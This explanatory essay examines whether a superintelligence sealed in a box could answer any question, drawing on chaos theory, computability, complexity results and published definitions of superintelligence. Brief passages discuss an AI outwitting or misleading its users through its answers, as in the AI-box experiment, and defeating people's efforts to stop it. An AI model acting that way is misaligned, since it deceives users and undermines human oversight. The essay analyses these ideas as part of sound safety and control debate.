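Some facts are missing from the box because they depend on details too fine for anyone to record. This happens in *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If δ is the error in measuring the system at the start, the error after a time t is roughly δe<sup>λt</sup>. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error that the user can tolerate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, which happens at the time

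T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times finer then lengthen the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. The next thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. To gain a year, the measurements would have to be about 10<sup>55</sup> times finer. A cleverer system could reduce δ by combining observations better, but the forecast would still lengthen only with the logarithm of that improvement.

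For some flows, this formula overstates how far ahead a forecast can reach. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in a fluid with eddies of many sizes, errors in the smallest eddies spread to larger ones, and that they spread faster the smaller the eddies are. Finer measurements confine the first errors to smaller eddies, but each refinement gains less time than the one before. In the standard theory of turbulence, each time the eddy size halves, the time errors take to spread to eddies twice as large shrinks to about 0.63 of what it was. If the last such step takes five days, the steps before it take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, 1.3 days and so on. Even an infinite number of steps adds up to less than 14 days, so no improvement short of perfect measurement would extend the forecast beyond that.

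Lorenz estimated that forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The argument depends on how much energy the small eddies have. If errors moved up in scale no faster among small eddies than among large ones, every step would take the same time, and finer measurements would keep extending the forecast, as in the simple formula.

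In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply chaos theory to superintelligence. They imagine a system whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics. Such a system might not do much better than people at a task if the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even the system can't do it well. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the second group. For example, they write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place.

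The starting error is never zero, because instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a simple chaotic system often remain predictable, so a superintelligence could describe typical January weather without knowing what the weather will be on the 14th. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

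Heninger and Johnson also extend the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and the two think it likely that this makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable. That might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone. They acknowledge that this is much more speculative than the argument about weather, because nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Manipulation also may not need detailed prediction. For example, a shop can count on selling more during a sale even if it cannot predict what any one customer will do.

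### The electron at the edge of the universe

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on why a superintelligence could not answer every question, describes the physicist Michael Berry's extreme illustration of how quickly errors can grow. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions between molecules. For ideal billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table would be enough after six or seven collisions.

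A rough calculation for air gives a similar figure. In a box 10 centimetres across, the electron pulls almost equally on molecules at opposite ends. The difference in pull shifts one molecule relative to the other by only about 10<sup>−141</sup> metres between one collision and the next. But molecules are round, so a tiny change in where two of them touch changes the direction in which they bounce, and their positions have changed much more by the next collision. Each collision multiplies the shift by roughly 300. After about 53 collisions, which take less than a hundred-millionth of a second, the shift is as large as a molecule.

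In reality, quantum uncertainty would spoil the prediction within a collision or two, long before the electron mattered. The example also concerns only the paths of individual molecules. The pressure of the same gas follows from its temperature and density by a simple formula, and a distant electron doesn't disturb it. So whether chaos matters depends on both the question and the system.

### Laplace's demon and the sealed system

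In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the state of everything in it at one instant, and was vast enough to analyse this data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intelligence, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. This thought experiment, now called Laplace's demon, may seem to show that enough intelligence could answer any question from inside a box.

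But Laplace gave his demon all the data as well as unlimited intelligence. If its knowledge of the present is exact and the laws are deterministic, chaos does not limit its forecasts, because an error of zero stays at zero however often it doubles. The sealed system has thermometer readings, satellite pictures and newspapers, all incomplete and none later than the day of sealing. If errors double every two days, they grow by a factor of about 7 × 10<sup>50</sup> in the 338 days from 1 January to 5 December 2026. A weather service with an ordinary computer and readings from 4 December would forecast the weather for 5 December far better than a superintelligence whose data ended on 1 January.

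### How close people are to the limits

Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, that the existence of limits on prediction does not show that people are near them. He was answering the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had argued that uncertainty builds up so fast that it limits how intelligent any decision can be. Sotala's main evidence is a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, called superforecasters, judged events 300 days away more accurately than other participants judged events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they also did better than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data, which shows that people with less information can predict better than people with more.

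The same draft repeats a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They say it would surely have been very different, but nobody could know how. A system sealed in 1870 would have faced the question of the third sibling three times, about people not yet conceived, and much of the next century's history would have depended on the answers. Superforecasters leave room for improvement in forecasts over a year or so, but their success is little evidence that anyone could forecast a century.

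Another reply is that a sensible user would not ask for such forecasts. People usually want a forecast because they have a decision to make, and they can ask for a plan that does not depend on one. A farmer who cannot learn next summer's rainfall can still learn which mix of crops would survive both a drought and a flood. In poker, nobody can predict the next card, but good players win more money over a long evening. *The Structure of Opacity* says that one thing a superintelligence would do well is find measures that work across many possible futures.

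This reply preserves much of the case that a sealed system is useful, but less of the case that it can answer any question. A plan can also leave the observing to someone else. For example, "Turn on the heating when the room falls below 18 degrees" requires a thermometer but no weather forecast. Where a short rule is not enough, the plan has to specify what to do in each case. Ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 cases, and a hundred produce about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is more than anyone could write down.

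### Questions that no program can settle in general

Even when the data determine the answer, the system may have no way to work it out. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. The program and its input completely determine the answer, so nothing is missing from the box.

If a program H could always answer this question correctly, one could write another program, Z, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. Z loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. So when Z is run on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

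A sealed system that runs on a computer is itself a program, so for some programs it will give the wrong answer, or none, when asked whether they ever stop. More intelligence may let it settle more of these cases, but never all. An oracle for this question, known as the halting problem, would be very useful to mathematicians. For example, one could write a program that checks each even number above two in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is such a sum.

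Mathematical proof has a related limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof from those axioms. Both theorems rule out a method that works for every case, but they don't show that any particular famous problem is beyond reach, so they don't conflict with AI's recent successes in mathematics.

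A system cannot always tell how much effort a question deserves, because, as *The Structure of Opacity* points out, no general procedure can decide whether a process has a shortcut or must be run step by step to learn its result. The essay adds that when no shortcut is known, this usually means only that nobody has found one, and one may still exist.

### Answers that cost too much

Many questions have a method that always works but takes too long. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a given list of 300 names in an instant. But three billion users can form more than 10<sup>2,228</sup> groups of 300, and nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly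 faster in general than trying them all.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Tens of thousands of problems, including the one about Facebook, are related in such a way that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

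Nobody has published a proof that P and NP are equal or that they differ. The blog Computational Complexity advised readers on 3 December 2026 not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". He was optimistic because of a series of AI proofs that certain calculations cannot be done with less computation.

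One of these concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. It is defined like the determinant, except that no terms are subtracted. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows as a fixed power of the grid's size. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power. This had been a conjecture since the 1970s, when researchers regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP.

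Aaronson reports that OpenAI also proved that multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n<sup>9/4</sup> steps and cannot take substantially fewer. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by nearly five for large grids. These results are good evidence for both of the first two views, because AI found them by reasoning and the limits they establish apply to every possible reasoner.

Other supposed limits have turned out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI disproved in October, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new method's running time grows somewhat more slowly than that. But the method doesn't speed up NP problems in general. The best general method for the travelling salesman problem, which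 asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, still takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n cities.

The new method also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, note that a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use either.

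### When the worst case does not matter

Theorems about the difficulty of a problem usually describe its worst case, and real cases are often much easier. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* suggests that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even on computers millions of times faster than today's. Trying every route would take that long, since 200 cities have about 2 × 10<sup>372</sup> of them, but programs that rule out whole groups of routes at once are far faster. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

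*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that the bounds on superintelligence often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation. For example, a delivery company can use a route that is 1% longer than the shortest one. The question-in-a-box picture leaves less room for approximation, because the superintelligence is supposed to give the correct answer.

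Chess shows how hard it can be to tell whether a shortcut exists. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a Google DeepMind program that learned to judge positions by imitating the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The program chooses moves without searching ahead. It reached grandmaster level at fast chess but remained weaker than Stockfish, which does search. The essay takes this as evidence that no compact formula can replace the search. The evidence is only suggestive, since a larger or better-trained program might close the gap. But the result does show that quick judgments can replace much of a system's searching, provided that something did the searching beforehand.

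### The NP genie

People could rely more easily on a box that gave only answers they could check. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that knows more than anyone who has ever lived but can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person, so nobody needs to trust it. If the genie has nothing to point to, people learn that no such evidence exists. The name refers to the class NP, which covers problems whose solutions are easy to check, but Aaronson applies the idea to questions of every kind.

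He limits the genie to 1,000 characters of plain English and suggests asking where the Ark of the Covenant is, if any of it survives, where one could find intact dinosaur DNA, and what outline of a solution to P versus NP would let experts fill in the rest. A sealed system might answer the last question by reasoning alone. To answer the first two reliably, it would need stored data that point to the location, whereas the genie somehow already knows it.

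Readers of the post found problems with checking the genie's answers. One asked how anybody could verify that a wooden chest was the real Ark. Another pointed out that a convincing plan for stopping climate change may not work. A third doubted that the genie could give next week's lottery numbers, since nobody could show convincing evidence of a random result before the draw. Someone replied that one could buy the ticket and wait, which would check the answer but would not explain how the genie got it.

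### Six limits on any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six limits on superintelligence in a table. The first two columns below follow theirs, and the third adds what each limit means for a sealed system.

| Limit | What it includes | Effect on a sealed system |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the least energy needed to erase a bit, and the greatest possible speed of computation and density of information | Caps how much it can store and calculate |
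| Real time | Processes too complex to simulate precisely, such as weather, organisms and economies, run at their own pace | It cannot wait and watch, so it must do without the result |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time, energy and materials | Falls on the people who carry out its answers |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision | Leaves gaps in the data that it cannot fill after sealing |
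| Complexity theory | Problems such as those in P versus NP | Puts some answers out of reach although the data fix them |
| Logic | Gödel's theorem and the halting problem | Rules out any method that settles every case |

Physics sometimes sets a firm numerical limit on computation. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The strongest standard version of the cipher AES has 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys. Even if testing a key meant erasing only one bit, testing all of them would use the Sun's entire energy output for about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. A computer that ran colder or erased fewer bits would need less energy. A system that found a flaw in the cipher might need hardly any, and no one can tell from the laws of physics whether such a flaw exists.

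The table leaves out values. *The Structure of Opacity* counts them as a separate obstacle, because people who want different things may disagree about what to do even when they agree on all the facts. A superintelligence could explain the trade-offs, but it could not derive the right compromise unless people first agreed on how to reach one.

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would stop improving near the human level, and they concede that the limits they describe rarely show whether a particular achievement is possible. A cure for ageing, one of their examples, might follow from papers already in the box, or it might depend on measurements nobody has made. Researchers may learn that measurements are missing only by searching the papers for a cure and failing to find one.

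## Definitions that make action the mark of superintelligence

The third view defines superintelligence by what a system can get done. If a cure for ageing depends on measurements nobody has made, for example, the system must be able to get them made. A box that only answers questions would therefore not qualify, however good its answers were. Some definitions of superintelligence assume live data and the power to act, while others concern only thinking, so a sealed system would meet some and fail others.

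### Bostrom's "any intellect"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field people care about. Later writers often quote this definition, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it in a collection of definitions of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom's definition doesn't require sensors, hands or an internet connection, and he counts oracles among the types of superintelligence.

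The definition does not settle whether the system must act, because "cognitive performance" is ambiguous. For example, a sealed system might know better than any manager how to run a hospital, yet it could not notice that tonight's shift is short of nurses. The system could qualify as superintelligent if performance means the quality of its thinking, but not if performance means how well the hospital runs.

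In the comments on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the head of Anthropic, one reader quotes another wording of Bostrom's definition, which mentions social skills. Social skills raise the same difficulty, because a sealed system could write a better letter of condolence than most people can but could not see that a guest had grown bored.

The same reader quotes the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. All three could exist inside a sealed box. A million copies of a system could argue there for what would seem like centuries without learning current facts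 about the outside world, such as today's price of bread.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs and machines. They started from ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and found that these generally describe someone who interacts with their surroundings, has goals, and must adapt to situations nobody could fully anticipate. They therefore defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

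To express this mathematically, they let the agent and its environment take turns. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent in words what its goal is. Like a dog in training, it has to work out which actions bring rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

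The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sum runs over every computable environment in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
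- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> works like the weights in Solomonoff induction, so each extra bit in an environment's description halves that environment's influence on the score. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.103. A specialist that earns 0.2 in the simpler environment and a perfect 1 in the more complex one scores 0.2/8 + 1/32, or only about 0.056.

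Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They argue that it would score lower than a very simple program that remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, a forum essay that compares several definitions, reports two changes that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would make to Legg and Hutter's definition. The first is to give credit for efficiency. Legg and Hutter had already rejected this idea, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. The second is to count only the real world, since an agent will never meet most of the possible environments. Genewein and colleagues accept that one could limit the sum to tasks of human interest, but a strict limit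 would invalidate many of the theorems about the best possible agent.

That agent is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced the history so far and weights each one as Solomonoff induction would. It then predicts possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) contrasts this with Solomonoff's original theory, in which a system only thinks about its observations. No computer can run AIXI exactly, for much the same reason that none can run Solomonoff induction. AIXI is also best only on average, so a specialist may beat it in a particular environment.

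An agent faces a problem that a pure predictor does not, because its actions affect what it observes. Trying an unfamiliar action may reveal something useful, but the agent gives up the reward it would have received from a familiar one. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate curiosity mechanism to deal with this. It explores while the likely gain in later rewards outweighs the reward it gives up, and stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

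Legg and Hutter illustrate the trade-off with two agents, setting aside the limit on total reward. One soon finds an action that gives a reward of 0.9 per round and keeps repeating it. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 per round, and then gets 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has a total of 36 and the other agent has about 90. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds and leads 936 to 900 after 1,000.

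Legg and Hutter therefore object to intelligence tests that only require spotting a pattern, such as the next number in a series. They write that success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

### Ten pulls on two levers

A small game shows what observation can add. A player has ten pulls to divide between two levers that look alike. One lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the one with the reward.

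A player who never sees the results has an even chance on each pull, so every strategy earns 5 on average. Ten pulls on the same lever earn either 0 or 10, while five on each earn exactly 5. A player who sees the results knows after one pull which lever pays. The first pull earns 0.5 on average and the other nine earn 1 each, for an average total of 9.5.

| Pulls | No feedback | Feedback | No feedback, but a stored record of which lever pays |
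|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 99.5 | 100 |

Without feedback or a record, even the most intelligent possible player could not average more than 5 in ten pulls, while a small child with feedback could average 9.5. But a sealed system with the right record would earn 10, so feedback matters here only when the stored data do not include the answer.

A record can also go out of date. Suppose that after each pull, the levers have a 10% chance of swapping roles. A player who knows which lever paid at the start, but sees no results, earns about 7.2 in ten pulls. A player who starts with no record but sees the results earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. Over 100 pulls, the player with the old record earns 52.5 and the player with feedback earns 89.6. The sealed system's old bread prices become less useful in the same way.

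The sealed system could still give good advice: "Pull the left lever. If it pays, stay with it; otherwise, switch." A user who followed this advice in the original game would earn 9.5. The user would do the observing, as with the rule about turning on the heating when the room gets cold.

### DeepMind's levels and its standard for ASI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which researchers at Google DeepMind first published in 2023, says much less about interaction with the world. It ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the performance levels, which run from 0 for no AI to 5 for a system that outperforms every human. A level 2 system performs at least as well as half of skilled adults, and a level 4 system at least as well as 99% of them.

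The framework reserves the term ASI for a system that reaches level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks, according to the version of its table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Physical abilities would make a system more general but are not required, according to *Levels of AGI*, a set of notes on the framework. The framework also ranks systems by their potential, whether or not anyone has put them to use.

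A sealed system could do well by this standard, since proving theorems, translating novels and drafting contracts don't require a body. But the tasks also include learning new skills, and in the strict form of the picture, the system returns to the same state before every question. It could learn a card game from a description in one question and play a hand well, but it would forget the game before the next question.

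*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from the same company, lists ten faculties that general intelligence probably needs. They include perception, which is the ability to take in and process sensory information, and generation, which covers movement and computer control as well as speech and text. A system without sensors could still be tested on perception, because a tester could put a photograph in the question and judge from the reply how well the system interprets it.

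Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard for ASI in 2026. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must beat large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI must reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to do better in one year than people could in 200,000 person-years.

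The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, experts without this limit could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

The experts, however, are not in a box. A sealed system could compete with them on nearly equal terms at proving a theorem. But to find out whether a new drug lengthens life, the experts can give it to volunteers and follow them for ten years, while the sealed system has only the earlier research it holds. Even an ASI with laboratories might not be able to get the same result in one year, because Genewein and colleagues' own table lists real time as a limit.

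They also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it would make almost no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because it might be much harder still to meet. A sealed system could not meet it, because one person with a telephone could improve the system's performance by calling someone for information it lacks.

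### Predicting and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write of AI systems "predicting and steering the real world", where steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the idea with the chess engine Stockfish. A person playing against Stockfish can confidently predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill at chess. Likewise, as an AI gets smarter, it becomes easier to foresee that it will achieve its goal, even though its exact actions become harder to foresee.

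A sealed system can predict, but it can steer only through people who act on its answers. This is easier in chess than in most settings, because a single line of text can record the position of every piece. A user could type in the position, play the recommended move on a real board, and return with the new position after the opponent's reply. The system could win the game this way because each question would contain nearly everything that matters about the board. A single line of text couldn't hold nearly everything that matters about a company or a city, and the user would have to know which facts to include.

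*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* goes further, arguing that people should worry about any AI that can and will outwit them when its goals conflict with theirs. Such an AI need not be good at everything. It could pose a threat without understanding how to make cheesecake, for example. Overriding a person's wishes is not enough to meet the definition, because an airport train that takes a passenger to the wrong terminal does that without outwitting anyone. A sealed system could outwit people only through its answers, as the player in the AI-box experiment tried to do.

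### A country of geniuses in a datacentre

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay, begins its definition of powerful AI with "pure intelligence". The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and writing. A footnote defines intelligence here as a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

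The definition also gives the system every interface available to a remote worker, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It "does not just passively answer questions", but can work alone for days or weeks and ask for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

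A sealed system might have the pure intelligence and the speed, and there could be millions of copies of it, but it would lack the interfaces. Amodei's argument about biology depends on them. Many biologists say that AI can analyse data better than they can but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are imagining a tool for data analysis instead of a virtual biologist who designs experiments, gets them done and invents new ways of measuring. This reply would not work for a sealed system, which could design an experiment but would never see the result.

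The table compares what each definition assumes. Where a definition leaves something unspecified, the last column gives the interpretation most favorable to a sealed system.

| Definition | Inputs | Actions | Could a sealed system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if "performance" means the quality of the thinking |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | An observation and a reward every round | An action every round | Only if one scores the system as it would be without the seal |
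| *Levels of AGI*, level 5 | Whatever a non-physical task supplies | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Mostly, though it keeps nothing it learns |
| DeepMind's ASI of 2026 | Not stated, but the experts it competes with can gather data | Virtually everything people do | No, because it would lose wherever a task needs new data |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's predicting and steering | Enough to keep on course | Whatever brings about the outcome | In part: it can predict, but steers only through its users |
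| Outwitting people | Enough to anticipate them | Whatever defeats their efforts to stop it | Possibly, by misleading its users |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Text, audio, video and the internet | Everything a remote worker can do, and control of equipment | No |

### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

Amodei's system can observe and act far more than a sealed box can, but some people think it also falls short of superintelligence. In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, the LessWrong user RobertM argued that Amodei does not have in mind what RobertM calls superintelligence. RobertM roughly defines believing in superintelligence as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would greatly increase the ability to steer the world, and that building such a system is practical. RobertM thinks the achievements Amodei expects from the country of geniuses are too modest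 for a real superintelligence.

Several readers disagreed. One replied that a country of geniuses in a datacentre is plainly a superintelligence, and that Amodei expects it to take longer to solve everything. Another checked Bostrom's definitions and those in dictionaries, and found that they require a superintelligence to be much smarter than people but not to have any particular impact. This reader suggested the post should have said that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does.

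RobertM conceded that the word was a sloppy label for a bundle of beliefs. One is that vast differences in intelligence can quickly produce results that look like magic, by getting around seemingly fundamental bottlenecks. RobertM offered to use a better name if anyone had one.

A comment on the post quotes an interview in which Amodei discusses diminishing returns to intelligence, saying that the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go but that in biology "at some level you just have to try things". Amodei doubts that a "Machine God" would do much better at such problems than 100 million geniuses.

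The most useful reply divided the disagreement into three parts: how intelligent a system can become, how strongly the world resists change even by a very intelligent one, and whether the system has the means to make radical changes and no agreement to hold back. Its author guessed that Amodei and RobertM differ mainly about the world's resistance. If so, they could agree on how intelligent a system is and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent, because for RobertM the word also implies something about the world.

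### Ability and opportunity

The main weakness of defining intelligence by results is that what a system achieves depends on its opportunities as well as its ability. A good chemist who loses the key to the laboratory achieves less but is still a good chemist. In the lever game, a wire that shows whether each pull paid would raise a player's average from 5 to 9.5, but nobody would say the wire had made the player nearly twice as intelligent.

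Burnell and colleagues face the same problem when they discuss how to test AI. Modern systems combine a model with software and tools, and the parts can be hard to separate. They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

Legg and Hutter agree that an intelligent choice can fail where a less intelligent one succeeds. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets a note only by saying "yes". After a dozen notes, any sensible player will say "yes" again, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. The intelligent choice is still "yes", because intelligence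 means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows.

Their measure deals with bad luck by averaging over all environments. It also removes differences in opportunity, because all agents can observe and act in the same way and differ only in their choices. The formula works whether or not one counts the seal as part of the agent, but a sealed system's score depends on that choice. If the agent is only the system inside the box, one would have to connect it to each environment to score it, and it might do very well. If the agent includes the seal, it acts without ever learning what its actions achieve, and it would score badly.

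A defender of the third view can reply that deciding what to observe and do is itself an ability. Suppose two players must each identify a number between 1 and 1,000,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. The better player asks whether the number is above 500,000, then halves the remaining range each time, and needs at most 20 questions. The other asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, and needs about 500,000 on average. Both had the same opportunity, so the difference comes from ability. Scientists need the same skill to choose experiments, and a test made up only of other people's questions would not measure it.

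This is an ability, but the reply does not show that a sealed system lacks it. The user could ask the system what to ask first, put that question to the person who knows the number, and include the answer in the next request. The same method works for any task in Legg and Hutter's framework. Their agent is a rule that takes a history and returns an action, and a user can describe any history in words and ask, "What should I do next?" A system that always gave the best answer to that question would follow the same rule as the best possible agent, with the user making the observations and carrying out the actions.

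So the objection succeeds against any definition under which a system would stop being superintelligent if someone unplugged its camera. It gives less support to the "question in a box" picture, because the user who reports every result is supplying live data, one message at a time. Without those reports, the system's ability to choose good observations would not help it find the number.

Relaying messages also has practical limits. A task with a million steps would take almost two years at one step a minute, day and night. Some tasks leave no time for a relay. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must recognise a hazard quickly as well as correctly. Even the best advice would come too late if a passenger first had to type a description of the lorry ahead.

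A system may also need opportunities to act in order to acquire an ability. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's experience is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. A record shows what followed from the choices people made, but may not show what would have followed from different ones. A system that had only read about negotiation might therefore negotiate badly at its first attempt. It would then lack the ability, rather than have one that the seal had hidden.

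## Systems that take in data but only give answers

The fourth view keeps the "question in a box" picture's limits on output but drops its limits on input. The system, an oracle, may follow prices, instrument readings and newspapers for as long as it runs, but it only answers questions. Supporters hope to get most of what people want from superintelligence without building something that acts. Their hope depends on whether a system can be highly intelligent without having goals, and on whether giving an answer really differs from acting.

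### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's oracle, genie and sovereign differ in how much they leave to people. If a town needed a way across a river, an oracle would provide a design for a bridge. A genie would build the bridge on command and then wait for its next order. A sovereign with the long-term goal of improving transport might choose a site and start building before anyone asked.

According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thinks each type could more or less do the work of the others, so the important difference is how people might keep control of them. The types also overlap. A genie that describes its plan before carrying it out is partly an oracle, and a genie with a broad enough command is nearly a sovereign. Katja Grace adds that checking in with an AI once a day would delay it little, but requiring a person to understand every decision about how it used its own resources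 could slow it down enormously.

LessWrong's entry on oracles lists three kinds of systems that have no goals and only give answers. An advisor gathers data from the world and works out what its users should do. A question-answerer also gathers data, but only to answer the question it is given. A predictor takes in data and returns probabilities for future data. Predictors have received the most work recently, partly because a probability leaves less room for hidden advice than a recommendation does.

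*Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle as an AI that acts only by answering questions, so its definition counts answering as an action. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

### Whether answering takes a goal

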